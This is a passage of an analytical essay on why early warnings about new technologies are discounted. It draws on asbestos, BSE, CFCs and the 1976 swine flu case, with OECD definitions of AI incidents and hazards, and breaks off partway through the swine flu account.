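# Why early warnings about new technologies are discounted, and what this means for AI

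## What an early warning is and when it counts as discounted

An early warning is an observation or argument that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a technology of doing harm, made before anyone has established that it does. People gave such warnings about X-rays, benzene, asbestos and the gases once common in refrigerators, in several cases decades before governments acted. Other people have warned of dangers that never arrived. Researchers who study public health and accidents have long asked why those in charge set warnings aside, and how often they were right to. The spread of AI systems has raised the same questions about AI.

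In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British government factory inspector, reported on the dust in asbestos works. A government medical inspector had examined it under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Deane wrote that where the dust hung in the air of a workroom in any quantity, the effects were injurious, "as might have been expected". She was right, but the British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's collection of fourteen case histories, opens with those two dates.

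The historian Peter Bartrip thinks the century of delay after Deane's correct warning about asbestos looks like plain negligence mainly because we know how the story ended. For *Too little, too late?* (1998), he went back to the inspectors' annual reports and found asbestos in a handful of short passages, among many other dangers of factory work. Nobody reading those reports in 1900 could tell which passages would matter a hundred years later. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether officials ignored Deane or gave her remarks the weight they deserved at the time.

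### Signals, incidents and near misses

Deane's warning came from observation, but a warning can also come from reasoning, before there are any known victims. In 1974, a paper in *Nature* described a chemical mechanism by which chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Measurements over Antarctica confirmed the loss eleven years later.

For AI, the most widely used vocabulary comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets common standards for its members. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An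 AI hazard is a similar event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so. Hazards therefore include near misses, in which luck or a late safeguard prevented serious harm.

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* begins with a woman who was defrauded by someone posing as the actor Brad Pitt. This was an incident, but if her bank had stopped the first payment, it would have been more like a near miss. Even then, the label might be arguable, because Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health.

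Under these definitions, harm can come before release, for instance when a developer trains a model on copyrighted material without permission. The phrase "series of events" is included because small incidents can add up to a serious one. It can therefore cover diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people, or over so long a time, that no single case shows it. But somebody still has to notice that the events form a series. Similarly, a near miss becomes a warning only when a person infers a danger from it and tells somebody.

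The OECD applies the word "hazard" to events and circumstances, including features of a system's design and training. In what follows, the word has its older public health sense of a thing that can do harm, such as asbestos dust.

### Four outcomes

A warning may or may not lead to action, and the hazard may or may not be real, which gives four combinations.

| | The hazard was real | The hazard was not real |
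|---|---|---|
| **People heeded the warning** | Timely protection | False alarm acted on (a "regulatory false positive" if a government did so) |
| **People did not heed the warning** | False negative | False alarm passed over |

London's cholera outbreak of 1854 is an example of timely protection. The physician John Snow found that virtually all of the 83 people who had died around Golden Square in the first days had drawn water from one pump in Broad Street. On 7 September he recommended removing the pump's handle, and the authorities did so the next day. The outbreak was already declining, so removing the handle explains only part of its end. Still, Snow was right about the cause at a time when most medical authorities blamed bad air, thirty years before Robert Koch announced the discovery of the cholera bacterium.

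Most of the European Environment Agency's cases are false negatives. The sequel, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), describes these as cases where warnings existed but no preventive action followed. Statisticians use the same term for a study that misses a real effect. A case can be a false negative in the first sense but not the second, since a good study may find the effect and a ministry may still do nothing.

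The top row of the table is harder to fill in than the bottom. When people heed a warning and no disaster follows, they may have prevented it, or there may never have been one coming. Critics of precaution have cited the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, as a regulatory false positive. Little broke, but programmers had spent years on repairs, so either explanation is possible. The table also has no cell for half-measures, which make up much of real regulation.

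### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People who receive a warning do not know which column of the table they are in. Some are much closer to knowing than others, and the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the 2001 volume, distinguishes three conditions that people usually call "uncertainty".

Under *risk*, people know all the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. A hospital that buys software for spotting tumours can run it on ten thousand old scans whose outcomes doctors already know, and count the misses. This gives the hospital an error rate it can use as long as new patients resemble the old ones.

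Under *uncertainty*, people can name the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for their probabilities. Perset and Aranda mention incidents that arise when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, interact with one another. We can describe how two companies' purchasing agents might push a price to an absurd level. But for a new pairing of agents, in a market where neither has traded before, there is no record for estimating how often this would happen.

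*Ignorance* means that some of the outcomes are themselves unknown. Any example has to come from the past, because naming a present-day one would turn it into uncertainty. For years, most people who built image-recognition networks did not suspect that a change too slight for a human to see could make a network mislabel a picture. This was missing from their lists of possible failures, so estimating the listed ones more carefully would not have helped.

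A single material can be in more than one of these conditions at once. *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, includes a table of examples that lists asbestos as a known risk from 1930, but mesothelioma, the cancer now most closely tied to it, as a matter of ignorance until 1959. Deane's warning was about damaged lungs. By the agency's dates, she was writing three decades before asbestos dust became a known risk and could not have been warning of mesothelioma.

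The agency's editors also distinguish ignorance throughout a society from *institutional ignorance*, where the relevant information exists somewhere but has not reached those who decide. Their example is MTBE, a petrol additive that regulators assessed with the help of experts on engines and air pollution. Information that it would persist in groundwater and spoil the water's taste was available, but in other disciplines. The remedy for institutional ignorance is better communication. More research is the remedy when nobody has the information, but otherwise it may only use up time.

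### The ladder of proof

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before someone acts on it. Lawyers have long used several, and the agency's editors ranked four of them in 2001. The 2013 chapter expands the list to five and adds percentages, as the United Nations' climate panel does.

| Strength of evidence | Typical wording | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong (90–99%) | Beyond all reasonable doubt; statistical significance | Criminal law; proof of safety that Sweden's 1973 chemicals law required of manufacturers |
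| Strong (65–90%) | Reasonable certainty; sufficient scientific evidence | US food quality law; trade restrictions to protect health |
| Moderate (33–65%) | Balance of probabilities; reasonable grounds for concern | Much civil law; the European Commission's 2000 policy on precaution |
| Weak (10–33%) | Scientific suspicion of risk; available pertinent information | Action by Swedish regulators under the same 1973 law; provisional trade restrictions |
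| Very weak (1–10%) | Low risk | Household fire insurance |

The order of the levels is more useful than the percentages, which are rougher than they look. A civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities requires more than 50%, which falls in the middle of the "moderate" band. Strictly speaking, statistical significance does not belong on this scale. A result significant at the 95% level is one that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty if there were no effect, which is different from a 95% probability that the effect is real.

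The lowest standard of proof is the least expected but also the most familiar, since people insure their houses even when they think a fire very unlikely. Sweden's law appears twice because it set different standards for different parties. A regulator needed only a scientific suspicion to restrict a substance, while a manufacturer who wanted to keep selling it had to show beyond reasonable doubt that it was safe. Disputes about new technologies often confuse the question of who has to prove something with the question of how much proof they need.

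How much evidence is enough depends on the action it is meant to justify, such as a warning label or a ban. Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who helped to link smoking with lung cancer, gave examples in 1965. He thought slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong. Fair evidence might be enough to replace a suspect oil in a workplace. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel at home that they dislike.

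Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay measures against serious harm. Governments have adopted weaker and stronger versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, which has a weak version, governments facing serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protection. They may still delay for other reasons, including cost. Ministers at the Third North Sea Conference in 1990 had gone further. They promised to act against potentially damaging effects of substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things, "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Their commitment doesn't mention cost, but it covers a much narrower class of threats than the Rio Declaration.

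The European Environment Agency reads the North Sea wording as allowing ministers to act without proof of a cause, but still requiring some plausible evidence of a link. It objects to opponents' frequent use of the wording as permission to act on no evidence at all. The Agency's reading seems right, although the ministers did not say how much evidence would be enough.

### Discounting and reasoned rejection

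To discount a warning is to give it less weight than the evidence available at the time justified. Someone who examines a warning and rejects it for good reasons has not discounted it, even if it later proves true. Suppose a tester tells an AI company that its model has given a user dangerous medical advice. If the company repeats the test a thousand times, cannot reproduce the answer and records why it is dropping the matter, it has not discounted the warning. If nobody opens the tester's message, the company has discounted it, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Some discounting therefore causes no harm and is never discovered.

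One has to show what was known, who knew it, and which action that knowledge justified at the time. Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, distorts all three judgments. The 2001 editors knew of this danger and wanted conclusions based on "the spirit of the times".

Deane's case gives a mixed result on this test. Her superior, Adelaide Anderson, singled out asbestos as one of four dusty trades in 1898, citing cases of lung injury that doctors had attributed to the work. The inspectorate knew of the danger, because the remarks appeared in its own annual report, but few others did. Bartrip counts fewer than six lines on asbestos in the 536 pages of the following year's report, and one passing mention in the 891 pages of a standard work on dangerous trades from 1902. In 1917 the inspectorate held an inquiry, found no further evidence against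 asbestos, and concluded that it could take no further action.

Bartrip also repeats the explanation that Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, gave in 1930 for the late discovery of asbestosis, the lung scarring caused by asbestos dust. The industry was small (3,762 people at the 1921 census), the disease came on slowly and looked like tuberculosis, and inspectors lost track of sick workers who left the trade. These are fair reasons why few cases surfaced, but they also mean that the lack of cases should not have reassured anyone. The European Environment Agency calls this mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm", and its editors point out that checking the workers' health was quite feasible at the time.

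Whether officials discounted Deane's warning depends on which response one has in mind. A few injured workers and some jagged particles did not justify a ban in 1898, and Bartrip has the stronger argument on that point. But they did justify clearing the air, which inspectors pressed some factories to do, and finding out how many asbestos workers were falling ill. Apart from the 1917 inquiry, whose results the inspectorate never published, nobody investigated that until 1928. If officials discounted the warning, they did so by investigating too little.

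We can't learn from one case how often early warnings are discounted, and different parts of the question need different evidence. Case histories show how long the delays were and what reasons people gave for them, while counts of false alarms help test how often the doubters were right. Company archives can show what firms knew in private. Population studies are needed to detect harm spread too thinly for any one doctor or user to notice. Experiments can isolate how a near miss or a silent group affects a person's judgement, and accident inquiries can trace where in an organisation a warning stopped. AI incident databases give a partial view of the harms people have recorded so far. Philosophers and lawyers argue over how much proof to demand, and comparisons between industries help show which reporting systems get a warning to someone who can act on it.

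## Case histories of warnings that were ignored

Asbestos is one of more than thirty case histories published by the European Environment Agency, and much of what people now believe about neglected warnings comes from this collection. For the 2001 volume, the agency chose fourteen hazards, from overfishing to hormones in beef, whose effects were by then understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. Each author had to answer four questions: when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it and when, what their action or inaction cost and who paid, and what later decision-makers could learn. Authors had the most trouble with the question about costs, partly because few of them were economists.

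The 2013 volume adds about twenty case chapters, and this time the European Environment Agency set seven questions and had outside experts review the answers. Some of the added cases, such as leaded petrol, were old and settled, while others, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology, were still open at the time of writing.

### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

A year after Deane's report, Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said that ten people had been working in the carding room when he started there, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos*, their chapter of the 2001 volume, that nobody checked the man's story or examined the people still working at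 the factory. The inquiry left asbestos off its list. Murray may have contributed to this by adding that factories were said to be taking considerable trouble over dust, and that the disease was therefore less likely in future.

In the same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. In 1917 the British inspectorate decided that it could take no further action. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers had no better evidence than the inspectorate, but they stood to lose money if the suspicion was right.

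Britain's first proper study of asbestos workers came in 1930, when Merewether and the factory inspector C. W. Price reported on 363 of them. A quarter had asbestosis, including two thirds of those with twenty years or more in the trade and none of those with less than four. These figures were probably too low, since workers who had left because of illness were not examined. The government brought in dust controls the next year, but only for parts of the manufacturing process, and the inspectorate prosecuted just two firms between 1931 and 1968.

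In 1953 Turner Brothers, which ran a large asbestos factory in Rochdale, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. He found that workers with twenty years' exposure had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer, and he published in 1955 although the company's directors tried to stop him. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, another cancer. All but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. New British regulations in 1969 still took no account of cancer. The government tightened them in the 1980s, after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after a few months' work in an asbestos plant. It adopted a complete ban in 1998, which took effect the following year.

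Gee and Greenberg report that the inspectorate pressed for exhaust ventilation in the dustiest processes before 1914, so their claim that officials "simply ignored" the early reports by women inspectors is too strong for those years. It is easier to defend for the later decades. They cite a Dutch estimate, prepared for Greenpeace, that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, by which time most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, instead of in 1993. The Dutch government was expecting 52,600 victims in all by 2030.

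### BSE in Britain, 1986 to 1996

In November 1986 British government scientists recognised a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". It looked like scrapie, a sheep disease that was not known to infect people. Cattle were getting BSE from feed that contained the rendered remains of other animals. Officials at the Ministry of Agriculture saw at once that people might catch it, though they thought the chance acceptably small. Early in 1988 one of them told colleagues that there was no evidence of human infection, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

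Very little of this left the ministry. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, drawing largely on papers from the later public inquiry, report in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* that scientists at the ministry's veterinary laboratory were under orders not to discuss the disease with outsiders. The government's Chief Medical Officer learned of it 17 months after the ministry did, and officials told him then only because ministers wanted his support for leaving visibly sick cattle in the human food supply. Officials had recommended in February 1988 that the government slaughter those animals and compensate the farmers. The minister, John MacGregor, refused because he could not see where the savings would come from and thought it would hurt exports. Farmers had reported about 1,200 cases by the middle of that year, so compensation would have cost £1–2 million. Slaughtering almost the entire national herd,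 the only sure way to get rid of the disease, might have cost £12–15 billion.

An expert committee led by the zoologist Richard Southwood insisted at its first meeting, in June 1988, that sick cattle be kept out of food. The ministry also announced a ban on feeding cattle and sheep remains to cattle and sheep. It still allowed the remains in pig and poultry feed, which made up most of the renderers' market, and for about six years some of that material got into cattle feed. A ban on selling cattle brains and certain other offal for human consumption followed in November 1989.

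In May 1990 the British government's scientific advisers told policymakers that nobody could justifiably say BSE posed no risk to humans. In June the Agriculture Minister assured Parliament that beef from British cattle was "perfectly safe" and that science had clearly shown it. Ministers kept pointing to the lack of evidence of harm, but hardly anyone was looking for such evidence. The ministry had relied on the assumption that cows did not pass BSE to their calves, but did not start testing this until 1989, and it turned out to be wrong. The favoured explanation of the epidemic was that cattle had caught scrapie from sheep, but researchers did not begin testing whether they could until 1996. The European Environment Agency notes that nobody surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking animals were going into food.

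The promise of safety also discouraged cheap precautions. In 1990 slaughterhouse inspectors asked for a rule requiring workers to cut the meat from a cow's head before opening the skull, so that brain tissue would not contaminate it. Ministers were inclined to agree, but officials talked them out of it, arguing that people would next ask about spinal cords, and then about nerves and lymph nodes, which nobody could remove from a carcass. Slaughterhouses also had little reason to take the existing rules seriously. When enforcement officers made unannounced visits in 1995, they found 48% of slaughterhouses breaking the offal ban.

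The policy collapsed in March 1996, when the advisers concluded that BSE in food was the most likely cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, that had appeared in unusually young patients. *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* (Cleeland, 2018) reports that 164 people in Britain died of it and that farmers lost 4.4 million cattle to precautionary slaughter.

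The ministry's files show that officials identified the risk to humans within weeks, kept it to themselves and did not investigate it, although the economists Aldy and Viscusi write in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows* (2013) that the authorities failed to identify it. The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, found that the government had mostly chosen appropriate measures, though it often introduced them late and enforced them badly, and had not favoured farmers over consumers. In a passage quoted by EMFs.info, a website on electric and magnetic fields, the inquiry adds that most of those involved sincerely thought the risk remote but did not trust the public to take it as calmly. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find the inquiry's verdict on motives hard to reconcile with its own documents. The officials may have been sincere, which would explain their soothing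 statements but is a poor excuse for not doing the experiments.

### CFCs, 1974 to 1987

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, before anyone had measured any damage. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, and is then freed to repeat the process. A small amount of the gas could therefore destroy a great deal of ozone.

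In 1975, experts convened by the World Meteorological Organization issued the first international warning of a substantial loss of ozone, according to *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, a page from NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency. The organisation started a global ozone monitoring project a year later. According to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs in aerosol cans in 1978 and the European Community agreed on voluntary limits in 1979. Twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, promising cooperation and research but no cuts in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 introduced binding cuts.

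People disagree about whether the response to ozone depletion was quick. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, from the environmental policy institute IGSD, has the phrase "immediate global response" in its subtitle. The European Environment Agency's editors wrote in 2001 that regulators neglected the problem until the evidence was firm. In 2003, the agency credited the international measures to the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

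The order of events partly supports each view. Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their discovery of the ozone hole in May 1985, years after the American ban and two months after the Vienna Convention was signed. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed technology policy, therefore wrongly includes the convention among the discovery's results. The theoretical warning alone was enough for a partial ban in one large country and a treaty that set no limits, but binding cuts came only after scientists had measured the loss.

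Even that measurement owed a lot to luck. Farman's data came from a programme with other aims. The European Environment Agency says that scientists running a satellite programme designed to watch the ozone layer had detected the depletion earlier but set the readings aside because they thought them suspect. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman attributed the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

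| | First warning | First restriction | Later turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asbestos in Britain** | 1898 | Dust rules, 1931 (33 years) | Ban adopted, 1998 (100 years) |
| **BSE in Britain** | November 1986 | Feed ban, June 1988 (19 months) | Advisers link BSE to human deaths, March 1996 (over 9 years) |
| **CFCs** | 1974 | US aerosol ban, 1978 (4 years) | Montreal Protocol, 1987 (13 years) |

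The harm a delay causes depends on what happens during it as well as how long it lasts. Britain took less time to restrict cattle feed than the United States took to restrict spray cans, but BSE moved much faster. In the 18 months or so between the Southwood committee's first meeting and the offal ban, people ate, by one estimate, 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway to falling ill.

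The length of each delay also depends on which warning counts as the first. In 1979 a royal commission pointed out that feeding animal remains to animals could spread disease. It recommended minimum standards for rendering plants, but a new government dropped them. If that was the first warning about BSE, the delay was nine years rather than 19 months. If Merewether and Price gave the first warning about asbestos, Britain regulated within a year.

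### What set CFCs apart

Molina and Rowland had named a substance, a mechanism and a quantity that should fall if they were right. One research station with a suitable instrument could check their prediction without anyone's permission. Asbestos and BSE researchers needed material that others controlled. When the American doctor Irving Selikoff wanted to study asbestos workers in the 1960s, the manufacturer refused to show him its records, and he had to use a trade union's. The Ministry of Agriculture owned the brains of infected British cattle and was very reluctant to share them, even with senior American scientists.

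Governments could also restrict CFCs in stages. The American government had never promised that CFCs were harmless, so it could ban them in spray cans, where other propellants would do, and leave them in refrigerators for the time being. British ministers had promised that beef was perfectly safe, so every new precaution looked like an admission that it wasn't. People were also already thinking about the ozone layer because of a public argument in 1970 and 1971 over whether supersonic airliners would damage it.

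I would not put much weight on another common explanation, that only a few large companies made CFCs, which gave governments fewer parties to bargain with. Asbestos was also a concentrated industry, and Gee and Greenberg report that cartels there worked to hold back substitutes. With only one relatively successful case, we can't tell which of these advantages mattered most.

### What the delays had in common

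The 2001 editors drew twelve lessons from their fourteen cases. The lessons overlap, as the editors say, and most respond to one of four failures.

The simplest failure was that nobody systematically monitored the health effects of asbestos, benzene or PCBs, the oils once common in electrical equipment, although doctors had seen workers harmed by all three before 1900. The editors suspect that officials assumed any serious problem would become obvious in time to fix it. They therefore recommend long-term monitoring, a deliberate search for blind spots, and checks on how people use a technology in practice. Regulators had assumed that PCBs would stay inside sealed equipment, but the oils leaked. Researchers studied asbestos in factories, where the rules applied, and paid much less attention to the builders and insulation workers who cut it up on site. Julian Peto, who spent years studying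 asbestos cancers, called this a "stupid mistake".

When nobody looks for harm, people mistake the lack of evidence for evidence of safety. With asbestos, this mistake persisted for decades because the diseases take between ten and forty years to appear. Anyone who falls ill today was exposed when factories were dustier, so managers can truthfully say that conditions have improved since then. No one can prove that the new conditions are dangerous until another few decades have passed, by which time conditions have improved again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray reasoned this way in 1906, and others still did in the 1960s. Workers were also reassured by the healthy old colleagues they saw at the pensioners' party each year, but those who had died of asbestos disease were missing. Deane had warned against this inference in 1898.

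Two of the lessons address this failure. The editors want regulators to admit how much they do not know and to act on reasonable grounds for concern without waiting for complete analysis. These lessons are in tension with others on the list that call for more research, which does not always help. In the editors' case on pollution in the Great Lakes, each round of studies turned up more possible reasons why the bird populations had crashed. The best solution they found was in the work of the Swann Committee, which advised the British government in 1969 on antibiotics in animal feed. The committee identified questions that needed research but said its recommendations should not wait for the answers. The government acted on the recommendations at first, but their influence faded, and researchers did not properly follow up the questions about resistance until the 1990s.

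Often somebody in an institution knew of a danger, but the knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. This is institutional ignorance. The Chief Medical Officer was not told about BSE for 17 months, and slaughterhouse workers knew that colleagues were flouting the offal rules long before senior officials did. The editors suggest bringing in more disciplines, removing obstacles between departments, and listening to workers and local people, though workers can also be wrong, as the pensioners' party shows. Organisations can also forget what they once knew. American insurers judged asbestos correctly in 1918, forgot about it, and paid out enormous sums in claims in the 1990s. In a 2013 review, the European Environment Agency singled out obstacles inside institutions as an area where governments had made less progress since 2001.

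Acting early usually costs identifiable people money now and benefits people who can't yet be identified. In some industries, most famously tobacco, companies deliberately created doubt. Regulators can also have conflicting duties, as the Ministry of Agriculture did when it was supposed to both promote farming and protect consumers. The remaining lessons call for regulators who are independent of the industries they regulate, for proper attention to alternatives and to what the public values, and for as much scepticism about a product's benefits as about its risks. For example, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriages. Trials in 1953 showed that it did not work, but doctors went on prescribing it, and regulators banned it only after some of the patients' daughters developed a rare cancer. Nobody in 1953 could have foreseen the cancer, but there was already no good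 reason to take the drug.

### Judging with the ending in view

This story is persuasive partly because of how the editors chose their cases. Every case in the 2001 volume is a false negative. Even if nobody had monitored the hazard in any of the fourteen cases, the lack of monitoring would explain the failures only if people did monitor the hazards whose warnings they heeded, and a collection of failures can't show whether they did. The ozone case, the nearest thing to a success in the book, gives little support to this explanation, since the monitoring programme built for the purpose missed the hole. The same selection problem affects "harm expansion", the 2013 editors' observation that hazards such as lead and radiation turned out to do more kinds of damage, at lower doses, than people first thought. One would expect to find that pattern among hazards selected for having turned out badly.

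Many of the authors had also taken part in the events they described. Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone hole, had discovered it. Greenberg had helped to set up Britain's first register of mesothelioma cases, and Peter Infante, who wrote the chapter on benzene, had done the first study to follow a group of workers exposed to it. The editors acknowledge this. These people knew their subjects, but someone who spent years giving a warning is not the ideal judge of whether others should have listened.

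Everyone involved also knew how the stories ended. The editors had tried to guard against hindsight, but the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had shown in 1975 how hard that is. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* he had students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of the others that a different outcome had happened, so most of the endings were false. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The ending they were given also changed which facts in the passage they thought relevant.

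In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or to predict how other students who had not been told it would answer. Their answers still leaned towards the outcome he had given them, so trying to ignore it did not remove the bias.

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described the same difficulty from the side of those who receive warnings. She asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States, even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. That September, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour. The meaning of this request became obvious only after the attack, because Japan was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, and much of the other intelligence pointed to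 an attack on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter called the clues to the real danger "signals" and the irrelevant and contradictory ones "noise". The Americans had plenty of signals but no reliable way to tell them from the noise beforehand.

Her point fits some of the delays better than others. Deane's remarks were a few lines among hundreds of pages on other dangers. MacGregor's reasons for refusing to slaughter sick cattle include a small example of noise. His private secretary noted that sugar beet growers had also been arguing that compensation would stop a disease from spreading, and that the government had been publicly rejecting the argument. To the minister, the case for BSE compensation may have sounded like another group of farmers asking for money. But noise can't explain what happened to Doll's findings on lung cancer, because Turner Brothers had commissioned the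 study and understood the result well enough to try to suppress it.

The economist John Kay has argued that the asbestos tragedy was not fundamentally anyone's fault, and that nature had played "a cruel trick" on us. He is partly right. The European Environment Agency classes mesothelioma before 1959, and ozone loss before 1974, as cases of ignorance, so there was no warning to ignore. But his argument doesn't apply to the company's treatment of Doll, or to the 37 years in which there were only two prosecutions.

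Case histories are best when they rest on documents from the time, because a memo written in 1988 contains no hindsight, although hindsight may still affect which memos a historian selects. Such documents can show that people knew of a danger and said something else in public, as in the weeks before the minister's statement on beef. Case histories can also show what was feasible. Merewether and Price found asbestosis by examining workers and asking how long they had been in the trade, which doctors could have done in 1900.

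Case histories can provide a rough control when two governments had the same evidence and decided differently. In the mid-1970s American officials kept sheep exposed to scrapie out of food and animal feed, partly because they worried about a link with human brain disease. British officials had the same studies and did nothing. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone also draw on a comparison of BSE policy across Europe. Countries where one ministry both promoted farming and protected consumers, such as Ireland, generally took fewer precautions than countries that divided the two jobs, such as Austria. This comparison is better evidence than British memos that combining the jobs, as Britain did, was a mistake, though the countries differ in other ways too.

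Even a well-documented collection of failures cannot show how often a warning deserves to be believed. The 2001 editors tried to include some false alarms. They asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and discussed several, but printed none.

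## How often alarms turned out to be false

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for cases of needless precaution that the 2001 editors had not found. They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, from acid rain to a scare over baby bottles, and judged four of them to be real regulatory false positives. Two of the three researchers updated the work for the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume and kept the same four cases.

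Most of the cases came from just four works, whose writers generally thought the public worried too much. More than a quarter came wholly or partly from *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, published by the American Council on Science and Health.

### Sorting the 88 cases

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner set two conditions for a regulatory false positive. First, regulators must have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it. A ban, a restriction or a warning label counts as action, but a decision to do more research does not. Second, later evidence must give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took this phrase from the United Nations' climate panel, which used it to mean 67–95% confidence.

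For each case, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and only then for individual studies. They usually rejected the claim that a case was a false positive if experts disagreed about it, except where most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
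| **Real risk** | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| **"The jury is still out"** | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| **Unregulated alarm** | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| **Too narrow a definition of risk** | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics of precaution considered accidents and radiation but not waste |
| **Risk trade-off** | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism |
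| **Regulatory false positive** | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The second condition is very hard to meet. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A government following the precautionary principle may restrict a chemical on a reasonable suspicion, but under this definition the restriction counts as a mistake only once scientists are confident that the chemical is harmless. Many mistaken restrictions would therefore be classed as undecided for decades.

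The first condition excludes some alarms that were plainly false. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. No regulator had restricted the vaccine, so the case counts as an unregulated alarm.

Critics of precaution also complain that governments regulate minor risks too heavily, but the definition does not cover that complaint. If a government spends a fortune to remove a tiny but real danger, the case counts as a "real risk". Hansen and Tickner say that whether a rule is excessive is highly subjective. That is true, but the question is also a large part of what they were trying to answer.

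Only two of the four remaining cases concern a technology. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer, but the mechanism later appeared not to matter in humans. In 1968 the country's food regulator withdrew permission for irradiated bacon after studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses until the 1980s. International reviews have since found irradiated food safe to eat. The other two alarms were about diseases. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a blight destroyed much of the harvest again, but the blight did far less damage than the year before. The fourth alarm, over swine flu, did the most harm.

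### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began falling ill, most of them with that winter's ordinary influenza. One died on 4 February. Laboratories found an unfamiliar virus in samples from him and four other soldiers, and within days identified it as a swine flu similar to the 1918 virus, which had killed 40–50 million people.

*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that investigators later identified eight more patients from stored blood samples, making 13 in all. Antibody tests suggested that about 230 recruits had caught the virus, and none of the patients they interviewed had been near pigs, so it must have been spreading from person to person. But the last known patient entered hospital on 9 February. Later that month, doctors tested 95 more people with feverish illnesses at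 the base and found the virus in none of them, and nobody ever isolated it outside Fort Dix.

The government's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), David Sencer, who was director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time of the meeting, and his colleague Millar set out the committee's reasoning. They wrote that people under 50 had no antibodies to the new strain, and that for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. The manufacturers had to decide quickly, because they grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. A quiet spring was not very reassuring either, because in 1918 there had been an outbreak at an army base in April but the widespread outbreaks had come only in late summer.

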